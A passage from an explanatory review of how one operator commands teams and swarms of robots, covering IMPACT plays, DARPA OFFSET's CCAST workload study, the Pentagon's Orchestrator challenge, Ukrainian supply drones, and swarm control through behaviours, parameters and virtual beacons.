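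The eight operators also worked at a moderate pace, calling 388 plays in 16 hours of missions with IMPACT, or roughly one every two and a half minutes. Vehicles that nobody was using stayed on patrol and needed no commands. In RoboFlag, the flexible interface lost its advantage at eight robots, but operators there faced an active opponent, so this result need not contradict the success with 12 vehicles in IMPACT. The number of events that require a decision probably limits an operator more than the number of vehicles does.

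Operators could call plays by mouse, touchscreen or voice, but they used the mouse for 385 of the 388 calls, voice for three and touch for none. The designers had expected them to pick whichever method suited the moment. The touchscreens were imprecise, and the speech recogniser, limited by the software of its time, got more than a fifth of the words wrong even when people used phrases it was built to understand.

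Voice commands were also delayed when operators forgot to confirm them. Two operators called a play aloud and left it unconfirmed on the screen while they called others. They took about 14 minutes on average to complete the unconfirmed calls, and during that time an operator could easily believe that a vehicle was on its way. Operators liked using speech for questions, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest, and most asked aloud even though recognition was poor.

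The version with 12 vehicles also had a Task Manager, which lists what the operator has to do, and three of the eight operators called plays from it. In a separate study of teamwork, 24 people used a Task Manager that also showed who was responsible for each task. Half worked with a human teammate and half with an automated one. Participants rated its appearance, icons, priorities and clarity about the next step between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5. They also wanted three changes, each concerning something that the one-command approach tends to hide.

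Operators had to open a task to see how much of it was complete, so the new design puts a bar under each task and fills in a section of it as each step is finished. They had trouble telling which plays belonged to which task, so a task and all its plays now share a colour. They couldn't see at a glance who was responsible for what, so tasks now appear in a column for each person. *Lessons Learned* presents these as changes the developers had yet to test. The feedback suggests that once calling a play is easy, keeping track of several at once becomes a larger share of the work.

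### A comparison from 2025

In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues presented a pilot study from the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Twenty-two cadets, staff and faculty moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. They stopped to radio for permission to continue at three phase lines, which are lines on a military map that units use to coordinate their advance.

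Each participant did this twice. In one run, they placed a waypoint for every robot at every line, 12 in all, and had to keep the wedge in shape themselves. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line, and the robots automatically kept formation behind a leader. About every 30 seconds, a researcher asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robots could crash into each other.

The robots that coordinated themselves kept a perfect wedge, which scored 12 points. Participants who placed every waypoint averaged 9.45, and four of the 22 had collisions. The difference mainly confirms that the software worked, because it held the formation in the first condition and participants had to do so themselves in the second. Participants also answered 93 percent of the questions correctly when commanding the group, compared with 88 percent when directing robots individually.

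More surprisingly, cutting the waypoints from 12 to three saved no time. The group missions averaged 4.3 minutes and the individual ones 4.0, which is not a significant difference. Much of that time was presumably spent driving and waiting for permission, which fewer clicks would not shorten. Reported workload didn't differ significantly either. It was very low both times, at 12.5 and 14.2 on a 100-point scale, so a team command could not have reduced it much.

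The better answers are harder to interpret because planning ahead might have helped participants as much as commanding the group did. When commanding the group, they marked its waypoints in a separate mapping program before the robots set off, and then had little to do but watch. When directing robots individually, they were still placing waypoints between one phase line and the next. Aldridge and colleagues describe the study as preparation for harder missions, and by their own calculation, 36 participants were needed.

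### When plays help, and when an operator needs to take over

Plays have helped most when they fit the job, when the software's model includes what matters, and when the vehicles can keep doing useful work afterwards. They have helped least with work the operator must do separately for each robot, such as searching video. Commanding robots as a team also doesn't guarantee a manageable workload. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports that the swarm commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold in the field exercises of DARPA's OFFSET programme.

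Plays can do harm when they almost fit the situation. Researchers working on plays for the US Army use the term "non-optimal play environment" for a situation where no play, or only a poorly fitting one, would produce the behaviour the operator needs. They were also concerned that an operator used to plays that work may stop checking them (complacency), expect the usual result and miss a different one, or accept the software's suggestion against better evidence. Operators who always call plays also get little practice at controlling a vehicle without them.

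Goodrich and colleagues found some evidence on inattention in the simplest of their four experiments. Sixteen people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic, sometimes steering it directly and sometimes giving it a series of waypoints and leaving it to drive. The robot occasionally got stuck. People took significantly longer to notice when they used waypoints, but the delay disappeared when an alarm sounded and an icon flashed.

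An alarm is a simple remedy for a stuck robot, because software can easily detect that the robot has stopped. It helps much less when a play runs smoothly but does the wrong thing, such as flying reconnaissance in full view of the people it was meant to watch in secret. Someone has to notice the problem and be able to intervene.

The loss of manual skills through lack of practice is harder to study. The IMPACT trials took two days and a RoboLeader session about three hours, which is too short for a skill to fade. Participants in such experiments have also just been trained, often in manual control as well as in plays. An operator who has called plays for a year and then has to steer a damaged vehicle home would be less prepared than any of them, so regular practice without plays would be a sensible precaution.

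Manual control is therefore worth keeping both for improving on plays that are already working, as people did in RoboFlag, where performance was best when they had that option, and as a last resort when no play fits. Because an operator can steer only one or two vehicles at a time, manual control of part of a team is practical only if the rest can operate unattended. IMPACT's vehicles could do so because they returned to patrol, but the robots that stopped after a Team-Move could not, and their operators had little use for the command.

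## Commanding more than a hundred robots in field exercises

IMPACT's operators commanded a dozen simulated vehicles. Between 2017 and 2021, a DARPA programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested much larger teams of real drones and ground robots in mock towns where the US military trains. Over six field exercises, the teams grew and the missions became harder. In a typical mission, the robots searched a town for clues to the location of an important target, found it and secured it, while hostile devices disabled many of them.

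CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics) was one of two systems in the final exercise. Raytheon BBN led the team that built it, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT. The vehicles cost about $750 to $3,900 each. One operator, the swarm commander, directed them through a virtual-reality headset. CCAST works more like a planned team than a swarm, OFFSET's term for the vehicles, because a central program assigns vehicles to jobs.

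### From a tactic to a moving vehicle

OFFSET's word for a play is "tactic". Some tactics are as simple as Stop or Return to Launch, while others send a group to cordon off an area or explore the inside of a building. To inspect the outside of a building, the commander points a hand controller at it in a virtual model of the town and picks the Surveil tactic from a menu.

The commander can then specify the vehicles in one of three ways. Naming them by call sign gives the most control but takes the longest. If the commander gives a label instead, any vehicle with that label accepts the tactic. The commander can also let the central program, called the dispatcher, choose. For example, surveying a building's exterior requires a set number of drones with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera, so the dispatcher looks for nearby vehicles of any make with the right cameras.

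The dispatcher translates the tactic into instructions and sends them over an LTE network, the technology mobile phones use. The vehicles then plan their own paths and change them as they meet obstacles. The drones climb above the rooftops, cross the town and descend beside the building to look at its walls. If one drone's battery runs low, another can take over its part of the job. Playbook's planner worked out routes centrally, but leaving them to the vehicles probably suits a town better, because buildings often cut vehicles off from the network.

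Vehicles that set off together tend to get in each other's way. For some tactics the dispatcher keeps them apart, and for others the vehicles share their positions and avoid each other. A blocked vehicle first tries to find a way around by itself. If it stays stuck, the commander can stop it and send it somewhere else, or give it a Nudge, which makes a drone climb a fixed distance and plan again.

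Calling Surveil takes the commander about the same amount of work however many vehicles are involved, or O(1), as long as the commander lets the dispatcher choose the vehicles and none of them gets stuck. If the commander picks vehicles by call sign or nudges them one at a time, the work grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, or O(n).

CCAST's library also included tactics from outside the team. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes one that OFFSET tried at its third exercise. The user marks regions of interest on a tablet, and no central program divides them among the vehicles. Each vehicle compares where the group has spent its time with where the user wants it to spend time, and moves to reduce the difference. If the user gives a courtyard twice the weight of an equally large car park, the group should end up spending about twice as long over the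 courtyard. The paper argues that this frees the user from constant supervision, but it left measuring the user's mental effort to later experiments.

### Plans released in stages

The team wrote a mission plan beforehand and tested it with virtual vehicles in a simulator, so commanders did not usually start a mission by issuing tactics one by one. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) lists the planning software as one of the system's four main parts, alongside the vehicles, the dispatcher and the commander's interface.

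A plan is a tree of tactics. Each tactic starts when the mission begins, when an earlier tactic finishes, or when the commander gives a signal. In the headset, a signal appears as a red button with a raised cover, floating above the model town. Once the team has laid out the vehicles and switched them on, the software assigns the plan's roles to whichever vehicles have joined the network.

The first phase usually consisted of Surveil tactics that covered the town region by region. Each region had its own signal, so the commander could stagger the launches and reduce the risk of drones colliding on their way out or back. In the second phase, the robots acted on what they had found in the first, and in the third they secured the target. In one session with virtual vehicles, the commander used three signals to send groups to the west, east and centre of the town in about two minutes.

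With a plan like this, the commander mainly decides when each phase begins. One commander said afterwards that plans took little work but caused a lot of anxiety, because one wrong signal could have "very negative consequences". The commander had no real way to change a plan during the mission. When the robots found something unexpected, the commander responded with new tactics outside the plan.

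Commanders also had to issue new tactics when vehicles finished their old ones, because drones then flew home and ground robots stopped where they were. This happened many times over a shift of up to three and a half hours, since drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

### A display organised by tactic

CCAST's headset surrounds the commander with a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander can turn, enlarge or shrink. A flat map would have suited this job poorly because it can't easily show the side of a building or two drones at different heights.

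The display gives vehicles assigned the same tactic the same colour and lets the commander select them together, so sixty vehicles might appear as six groups. Pointing at a tactic highlights its vehicles. Pointing at a single vehicle brings up a symbol showing its type, equipment, battery level, connection and current tactic. A panel to the commander's left lists the tactics in progress, and one to the right lists hazards. A synthetic voice announces failures with phrases such as "Surveil failed".

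Vehicles are grouped by assignment, which may differ from what they are doing. A drone ordered to survey a building may be hovering over the launch area because other vehicles are blocking it. Commanders had some of their hardest moments when they had to find out which vehicles were actually carrying out their assignments.

The commanders did not have to watch video. CCAST had tried live feeds in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor, the network had little spare capacity, and vehicles were often out of contact. Instead, printed square codes represented people, bombs and clues. When a vehicle read a code, the software looked up its meaning and put an icon on the model. This removed the job of watching video, which had limited RoboLeader's operators and which IMPACT had given to a second person. On a real mission, somebody or something would have to recognise a bomb from its appearance,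 and if that were less reliable than reading a code, the commander would probably have more to check.

### How the team measured workload

OFFSET held its last exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, by Adams, Hamell and Walker, reports the workload of the two CCAST commanders. The team completed 20 shifts and has workload data for 12 of them, totalling 22.5 hours. Rain forced four of those 12 shifts into a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only virtual vehicles.

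The method splits workload into five components: thinking, listening, speaking, looking and physical effort. The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech, while a meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, neural networks estimated a level for each component from these readings, except for looking. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an existing model of a supervisor's work. They did the same for speech in the shifts where they had no usable recording. They then put the total on a scale from 0 to 100:

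overall workload = 100 × (measured components + averages for the missing ones) / 70.4

The divisor is the highest total in that model. A score of 60 or more counts as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. The paper's figure of 3.2 percent is 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates, not by all the estimates. The table compares the overload share with the number of vehicles available in each shift, which comes from the paper's appendix.

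| Shift in November 2021 | Real vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 (hotel) | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 (hotel) | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 (hotel) | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11th, 18:00 (hotel) | 0 | 17, later 93 | 0% |
| 12th, 08:30 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th, 08:00 | 93, later 0 | 118, later 80 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
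| 17th, 12:00 | 118 planned, later 81 | between 0 and 125 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Overload did not rise steadily with the number of vehicles. The highest share of overload came from a shift with one of the smallest teams, 26 virtual vehicles in a hotel. That shift also had the highest average workload estimate of the twelve shifts, at 52, yet the commander's own workload ratings averaged 22, the lowest of the twelve. The researchers had no speech recording or usable noise readings for the shift, so the estimate depended on heart rate, breathing, posture and substitute values. Either the commander badly misjudged how hard the work was, or the estimate was far from accurate.

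There are other reasons to treat the 3.1 percent as a rough figure. The neural networks had learned from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Stress raised the commanders' heart rates, which made the software overestimate their physical effort. The visual component stayed at an average value even when a commander was searching a crowded display, so the method probably missed some overload. The noise meter was faulty throughout, and in the five shifts where it worked, only 22 percent of its readings were usable. The researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings.

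The estimates are more convincing as a record of when workload rose and fell, because many peaks match what the commanders were doing at the time.

### When the commanders were overloaded

Visitors came to watch on 16 November, and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. At 10:00 the commander released a plan with eight tactics, and 74 real vehicles set off at least once in the first 35 minutes. During that time 16 percent of the workload estimates indicated overload, compared with 5 percent for the rest of the shift. Some of this overload was due to the audience, as the commander had reported the maximum stress level before the shift began and would normally have given blocked vehicles more time to free themselves.

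The highest workload estimate of the shift came at 10:07, after the launch. The commander was trying to find out which drones were still stuck above the launch area, and whether the returning vehicles had finished their jobs or been neutralized by hostile devices. The longest period of overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and involved similar questions about how many vehicles still worked and how many needed new batteries.

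The longest spell of the exercise came the next day and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The team had switched to 30 virtual vehicles because the network kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue tactics that the system failed to carry out. Real drones flew later in the shift, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, and some began to fall. The display had stopped receiving their positions, and the commander could not order them back until someone restored the connection.

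In interviews after the exercise, both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the automatic assignment. The dispatcher did not distinguish between real and virtual vehicles, so when the team wanted to launch only virtual ones, the commander had to select them in the launch area by hand. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. The same commander said "We were flying blind," recalling position data that arrived half a minute late or more.

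The commanders' effort therefore depended less on how many vehicles they had than on how many needed individual attention. Blocked drones, dead batteries and unexplained returns all required it, and bad weather and a poor network caused more of these problems.

### How strong is the claim about 100 robots?

Adams, Hamell and Walker answer their title's question with "Yes!", and the university's announcement, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, answers it with "Absolutely". The best evidence is the 16 November shift, when one commander deployed 103 different vehicles. There were 91 real vehicles and 30 virtual ones available, so between 12 and 30 of the 103 were virtual. Virtual vehicles are easier to command because they never block each other and don't need battery changes. The figure also counts every vehicle that took part at some point in two hours, so fewer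 than 103 may have been moving at once.

The largest deployment, on the afternoon of 18 November, is weaker evidence for the claim because two people commanded it. They deployed 110 of the 190 available vehicles (140 real and 50 virtual). One commander took the west of their part of the town and the other took the east. One said that sharing the job lowered the workload, but the other found the work harder, partly because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing. The researchers recorded workload only for the commander who said sharing lowered it.

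Some of the paper's vehicle counts are inconsistent. For 14 November, it lists 8 ground robots and 78 drones but gives the total as 93 instead of 86. For the largest deployment, one passage gives 50 virtual drones, while another passage and the appendix give 40. The appendix takes its numbers from briefings before each shift, so they are counts of what the team planned to have available. On 17 November the briefing listed 118 real vehicles, but wind and network failures kept nearly all of them on the ground for the first hour and a half.

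Oregon State University also states that the project deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously, but no shift in the appendix reaches that total. The number may come from the paper, which mentions 250 simulated vehicles as part of what the system could support over the whole programme.

Both commanders had helped develop CCAST since the programme began in 2017, and they used the headset for three to eight hours a week. They knew how the route planner behaved and could fix a display fault during a shift. The evaluation shows what two experts could do with their own system, but gives little idea of how a newly trained soldier or firefighter would manage. Adams's research group had also developed the workload method, so the project had little outside checking.

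Only the commander gave the vehicles commands, but other people did much of the work. Some changed batteries, while safety spotters watched the vehicles outside. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that hostile devices had disabled. Another team member often told the commander which tactic to use and where.

Another OFFSET team divided the work more formally. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles: a commander, an operator, a health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set the objectives and adjusted the plan, while the operator directed the vehicles, reported intelligence and suggested tactics. CCAST's commander did more of this work alone, but both systems needed more staff than "one person for 100 robots" suggests.

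Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the commanders' workload but not how well the missions went, which is a more basic gap. They write that the commanders completed their missions successfully, but give no score, such as the share of targets found, and no comparison with a smaller team. Whetten and colleagues' simulated operator got the most done with half as many robots as the fan-out formula allowed, so 100 vehicles might not achieve more than 50. On 16 November, hostile devices disabled many vehicles soon after launch, and adding more would have helped only if enough of them had survived to do something useful.

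The evidence indicates only that an expert with a support crew can launch and redirect about 100 vehicles, most of them real, over a two-hour shift, with estimated overload lasting no more than a few minutes at a time. That is still a large advance on the dozen simulated vehicles in IMPACT. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. The comparison fits the times when CCAST was working well, but at other times the commander had to deal with individual vehicles.

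### The Pentagon's Orchestrator

The US military now wants software that would let people without specialist training command mixed fleets. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* announced a competition with up to $100 million in awards. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, runs the competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Companies must build software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch-based instructions into actions by many kinds of vehicle. They compete in a series of sprints, and any company that fails one is eliminated.

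CCAST's commanders had four years of practice with their system. The Pentagon wants any member of the armed forces to be able to give the Orchestrator orders in plain English, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*. DroneDJ (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in February that the Orchestrator contest had five phases and that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were among the companies selected.

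On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) summarises the announcement, which describes software that lets one operator direct vehicles across several domains. It gives no number of vehicles, error rate or workload figure, and does not explain what the advance was. The results will become public when the challenge ends. TechRadar had described the challenge as a six-month competition, but ten months after the launch there were still no published results. The companies may well have demonstrated working software to the military, but the public evidence so far only describes what the software should do.

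The launch announcement is clearer about how the Pentagon would like to divide decisions between people and software. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants people to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" and let the software program the fleet's behaviours. In Miller's terms, that combines goals, constraints and policies, whereas a CCAST commander mostly chose from ready-made tactics.

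Donovan also calls the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. Neither announcement names a specific decision that the software must leave to a person, such as approving an attack. It is also hard to keep a clear understanding of a large fleet at all times. On 16 November 2021, a commander who had helped build CCAST needed several minutes to work out which of its vehicles were still working.

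### Ukraine's supply drones

Ukraine already uses group control at the front, though for a simpler job. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes drones that carry supplies to soldiers. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly themselves to the destination without GPS, which makes them harder to stop by jamming. The operator can switch between all of them with a click in one interface, and takes manual control in the final minutes of the mission.

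The ministry reports that one of the first units to use the system regularly, the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, doubled its deliveries within a month. This evidence comes from real operations, and none like it is public yet for the Orchestrator, but it is hard to interpret. The statement does not give the number of deliveries, how many drones each operator handled, or how many were lost. Deliveries could also have risen because the unit received more drones or had better weather. The ministry presents the technology as a success and is working to expand its use, so it has a reason to choose a favourable example.

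The operator decides where the supplies should go. The software chooses the routes and flies the aircraft until the last stretch, which the operator flies, presumably including the landing or the drop. Sending out the group takes the operator the same amount of work however many aircraft there are (O(1)), but the work in the final minutes grows in proportion to their number (O(n)).

The fan-out estimate therefore still applies. Suppose each drone flies itself for 15 minutes and then needs three minutes of manual control. One operator could handle 15/3 + 1 = 6 drones if they arrived at least three minutes apart. Launching them one after another would help space them out. If two arrived together, one would have to wait near the front line, using up its battery, while the operator flew the other.

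## Controlling a swarm through shared behaviours, parameters and virtual signals

In CCAST and Ukraine's supply system, software gives each vehicle its own job or route. The robots in a swarm get no individual instructions, so the operator has to control them through something they share: their local rules, the numbers in those rules, the surroundings they sense, or a steering signal that reaches all of them at once. One command can reach every robot, but the group's response is harder to predict.

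### Switching to another behaviour

In behaviour selection, the operator picks an algorithm from a library and every robot runs it until the next command. This resembles calling a play, except that a play can give vehicles different roles.

Two common behaviours are dispersing and gathering. To disperse, each robot works out which part of the area is closer to it than to any other robot, moves towards the middle of that part, and recalculates as its neighbours move. On open ground, the robots end up well spread out. To gather, the robots converge on a meeting point using only their neighbours' positions, and the operator doesn't have to choose the point. The mathematical guarantees for both methods assume open space, so they may not hold among obstacles.

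In their 2015 survey, Kolling and colleagues consider behaviour selection effective for robots that can operate on their own between commands. It also needs little radio communication, because the operator sends commands only occasionally. The operator must recognise what the swarm is doing to choose the right behaviour and the right moment to switch. The operator can also choose only from behaviours already in the library. If the robots can disperse or gather but the job is to line up along a river, someone, or perhaps a language model, must first write another behaviour.

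### Changing a number in the shared rule

In parameter setting, the robots keep the same algorithm and the operator changes a number in it. This allows finer adjustments than choosing between ready-made behaviours. But the operator wants a particular result from the group, and the number controls how each robot reacts to its neighbours.

Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, showed how complicated the connection can be. They built a model of fish schools and bird flocks that researchers have since applied to robots. Each individual has three zones around it, with radii r_r (repulsion), r_o (orientation) and r_a (attraction), from smallest to largest. Ten times a second, it chooses a desired heading, d:

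- If any neighbour is closer than r_r, the individual heads away from the neighbours in that zone and ignores everyone else. Here d = −(the sum of the directions to those neighbours).
- Otherwise, it tries to match the headings of neighbours between r_r and r_o, and to approach neighbours between r_o and r_a. Here d = ½(d_o + d_a), where d_o is the sum of the headings in the orientation zone and d_a is the sum of the directions to neighbours in the attraction zone.
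- If only one of those two zones has neighbours in it, the individual uses that zone's sum alone. If it detects nobody, or the influences cancel out, it keeps its current heading.

Each direction is an arrow of length one, so within a zone a distant neighbour counts as much as a near one. The model then adds a small random error and limits how fast the individual can turn.

Suppose the repulsion, orientation and attraction radii are 1, 2 and 14 units. A robot has one neighbour 1.5 units away that is travelling north, and another 10 units to the east. No neighbour is within 1 unit, so the robot averages north and east and turns north-east. If the operator raises the orientation radius, r_o, to 11, the eastern neighbour is now in the orientation zone. The robot stops approaching it and copies its heading instead, so if that neighbour is also travelling north, the robot turns north. If either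 neighbour comes within 1 unit, the robot turns away from it and ignores the other.

With 100 individuals and r_r fixed at 1, changing the other two radii produced four kinds of group. Couzin and colleagues distinguished them by polarisation, which is how closely the headings agree, and rotation, which is how strongly the group circles its own centre.

| Formation | Zones that produce it | Polarisation | Rotation |
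|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered cluster | Little or no orientation zone | Low | Low |
| Rotating ring with an empty middle | Narrow orientation zone, wide attraction zone | Low | High |
| Parallel group whose members change places | Medium orientation zone, medium or wide attraction zone | High | Low |
| Rigid parallel group | Wide orientation zone | Very high | Low |

Couzin and colleagues call the disordered cluster a "swarm" and the ring's movement "milling". The group changes abruptly from one formation to another, so a small adjustment to a radius may do almost nothing or may reorganise the whole group. If the orientation and attraction zones are both narrow, the group is more likely than not to break up.

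The radii that produce a given formation also depend on the individuals. Most of the simulations give each individual a blind area behind it, and the ring nearly disappears without one. The ring also forms over a smaller range of settings when the group is smaller, so a swarm that loses members could change formation without any command. Speed and turning rate matter as well, so an operator can't safely reuse one swarm's settings on another with faster robots.

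Other flocking rules use weights instead of zones, and a single weight can change how tightly the group holds together. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) had people herd 25 simulated agents into a pen in virtual reality. The agents' flocking rule had separate weights for avoiding neighbours, matching their velocity and staying close to them. When the weight for staying close was high, the agents packed together like schooling fish, and when it was low, they formed a looser group, more like a flock of birds. The researchers set that weight, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an operator would have chosen a good value.

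### One setting, two formations

Even an operator who knows the table above can't always predict the formation from the radii. Couzin and colleagues held r_a at 14 and raised r_o in steps, keeping each value for 200 simulated seconds. Then they lowered r_o through the same values.

| Orientation radius r_o | Formation while raising it | Formation while lowering it |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Disordered cluster | Disordered cluster |
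| About 2 | Rotating ring | Parallel group |
| Well above 2.5 | Parallel group | Parallel group |

As r_o increased, the ring appeared near 1.5 and gave way to a parallel group beyond 2.5. As r_o decreased, the group stayed parallel until r_o fell below 1.5, then became disordered without forming a ring. The individuals have no memory of earlier formations, but those formations still affect the group's behaviour through the individuals' current positions and headings. A later review, Couzin (2009), describes this as several stable group behaviours under the same individual rules.

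An operator therefore cannot rely on a parameter value alone to produce a particular behaviour. Suppose a drone swarm is circling a building with r_o at 2. The operator raises r_o to 3 to move the group elsewhere, then sets it back to 2 to make it circle again. In this model, the drones would keep flying in parallel. To recover the ring, the operator would have to lower r_o until the group became disordered and then raise it again, and the drones would be no use for surveillance in the meantime.

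The operator therefore needs to know the swarm's current formation as well as the setting. A designer could hide this problem from the operator by offering "circle" as a behaviour and having the software take the swarm through the necessary steps. Steering a few leaders might also push the group from one stable formation to the other.

Researchers have rarely tested parameter setting as a way to command a swarm. When Kolling and colleagues wrote their survey, nobody had shown an operator moving a swarm between Couzin's formations by changing its parameters. One simulated system they describe lets the operator set drones' "personality" through values for conformity, sociability, dedication and disposition, which affect how the drones bid for targets. Its developers had not tested it with users.

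### A fluid that people can shape by hand

Parameters would be easier to use if people already had a sense of what each one did. *Fluidic Body*, from November 2026, tries to provide that sense by treating each robot as a particle in a simulated fluid. Viscosity determines how strongly neighbouring robots match velocities, and density determines how closely they pack together.

Opening the hand lowers both values, so the swarm becomes soft and flows around obstacles. Closing it raises both, which makes the swarm hard enough to push an object. The operator can also raise the hand to spread the robots out, and the outline of the hand marks the area they should fill.

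The developers first tested the soft and hard settings without a human operator, running each 50 times on two tasks. They compared both with a standard collision-avoidance method that used fixed settings.

| Controller | Got every robot past the obstacles | Pushed the object to its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Soft fluid | 98% | 36% |
| Hard fluid | 70% | 100% |
| Standard collision avoidance | 16% | 100% |

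Soft robots spread around the object and pushed it from the wrong sides. Hard robots could get caught in a recess while the rest of the group moved on. The best argument for letting the operator change the setting is that neither one worked well for both tasks.

Seventeen people then controlled 16 simulated robots in virtual reality. In the hardest task, they had to push an object out of the way and then take the swarm through the gap. All 17 succeeded with the fluid and rated their workload at 30 out of 100, compared with eight successes and a rating of 63 with the standard method. The differences were not significant when obstacle avoidance and pushing were separate tasks. The researchers had shown participants how to switch settings but not when, and the participants chose soft for obstacles and hard for pushing, which suggests that the comparison with a fluid helped them understand the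 parameters.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from changing the parameters. With the standard method, each robot followed one joint of the hand, and nothing drew a stray robot back to the group. Even the hard fluid got past the obstacles far more often than that method did. A fairer test of parameter setting would have used a baseline in which people could steer the fluid but not change it. Participants also had only two presets, which is closer to choosing between two behaviours than adjusting a number.

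The developers also let 88 conference visitors try real robots on a table. Visitors rated their sense of control over the swarm 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their most common complaint was the delay between moving a hand and seeing the robots respond. The host computer could send commands only ten times a second, and the two-wheeled robots had to turn before moving in a new direction. The computer also received every robot's position from a projector-based tracking system and planned paths around obstacles. An outdoor swarm would need a substitute for this equipment.

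### Virtual beacons and pheromones

The operator can also use environmental influence, which changes what the robots sense instead of the rules they follow. For example, the operator can place a virtual beacon, which exists only in software and has a position, a range and an effect, such as attracting robots, repelling them or switching them to another behaviour. The beacon works until the operator removes it, so it also affects robots that enter its range later.

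Beacons are therefore good for instructions about places, such as "keep out of this yard" or "turn left at this gap". The operator doesn't need to know where the robots are, because a transmitter can send the signal to every robot in an area. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) describes a study in which 20 people used attracting and repelling beacons to guide a simulated flock through two mazes. The researchers found the beacons relatively simple to learn.

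Virtual pheromones work more gradually. Ants leave chemical marks that tell other ants where to find food. In the system that Walter, Sannier and colleagues (2005), in *UAV Swarm Control*, describe, drones leave marks on a digital grid, with different kinds for targets, threats and places where a drone already is. The computer updates each kind of mark in every cell:

new strength = E × old strength + new marks from drones + marks spreading in from neighbouring cells

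E, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a mark's strength that remains after evaporation at each step. If E is 0.9, a mark that nobody renews falls below half its strength after seven steps. Old information therefore fades without anyone deleting it.

Each drone then picks a neighbouring cell at random, with the odds favouring attractive marks. Suppose seven of the eight cells around a drone have a weight of 1 and the eighth, which holds a target mark, has a weight of 9. The drone moves to the marked cell with a probability of 9/16, or about 56 percent. Over time many drones will drift towards the target, but the operator can't predict which ones or exactly when. Because the choice is random, a repulsive mark is a poor safety barrier unless it reduces the chance of entry to zero.

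Walter and colleagues simulated 50,000 drones with this system to measure how long a computer took to update the pheromones and move the drones. No operators took part. A graphics processor was 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary processor, and they calculated that a single PC could run a swarm of that size in real time. Kolling and colleagues' survey makes swarm control sound more advanced than it is by describing operators using pheromones to control up to 50,000 simulated robots, and Barca repeats the figure.

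They only proposed the tool that would let a commander mark areas of the map. Their test shows that computing power need not limit the size of a simulated swarm, but it does not show how well a person could direct one. Evidence from large physical swarms is also scarce. Barca notes that researchers still test most methods in simulation or with a few robots.

### Selecting robots or placing beacons

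Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, compared beacons with direct selection in a foraging task with 32 participants, mostly students. Both groups used the same seven behaviours: stop, come to a point, leave a point, gather, disperse, wander at random, and travel in one direction. One group dragged a box around some robots and gave the selected ones a behaviour. The other group could only place beacons, which switched the behaviour of any robot within range.

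The simulated robots had to collect information from people who appeared at random places, about one every four seconds. Each person was worth 1 to 50 points, which shrank while no robot was close enough to collect them. The robots also had to stay in contact with a base station by relaying messages to each other. After 25 minutes of training, participants completed seven five-minute missions on maps that ranged from open ground to cluttered buildings. About 1,875 points became available in each mission.

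These are the averages for missions with 100 robots:

| | Selecting robots | Placing beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions from the operator | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Total changes of behaviour by robots | 428 | 1,027 |

Beacons changed the behaviour of more robots with fewer instructions, but participants whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower, probably because a beacon also affects robots that are already doing something useful. The better method here was to select and redirect only part of the swarm. Participants who did this typically redirected about a tenth of the robots at a time, every five or six seconds.

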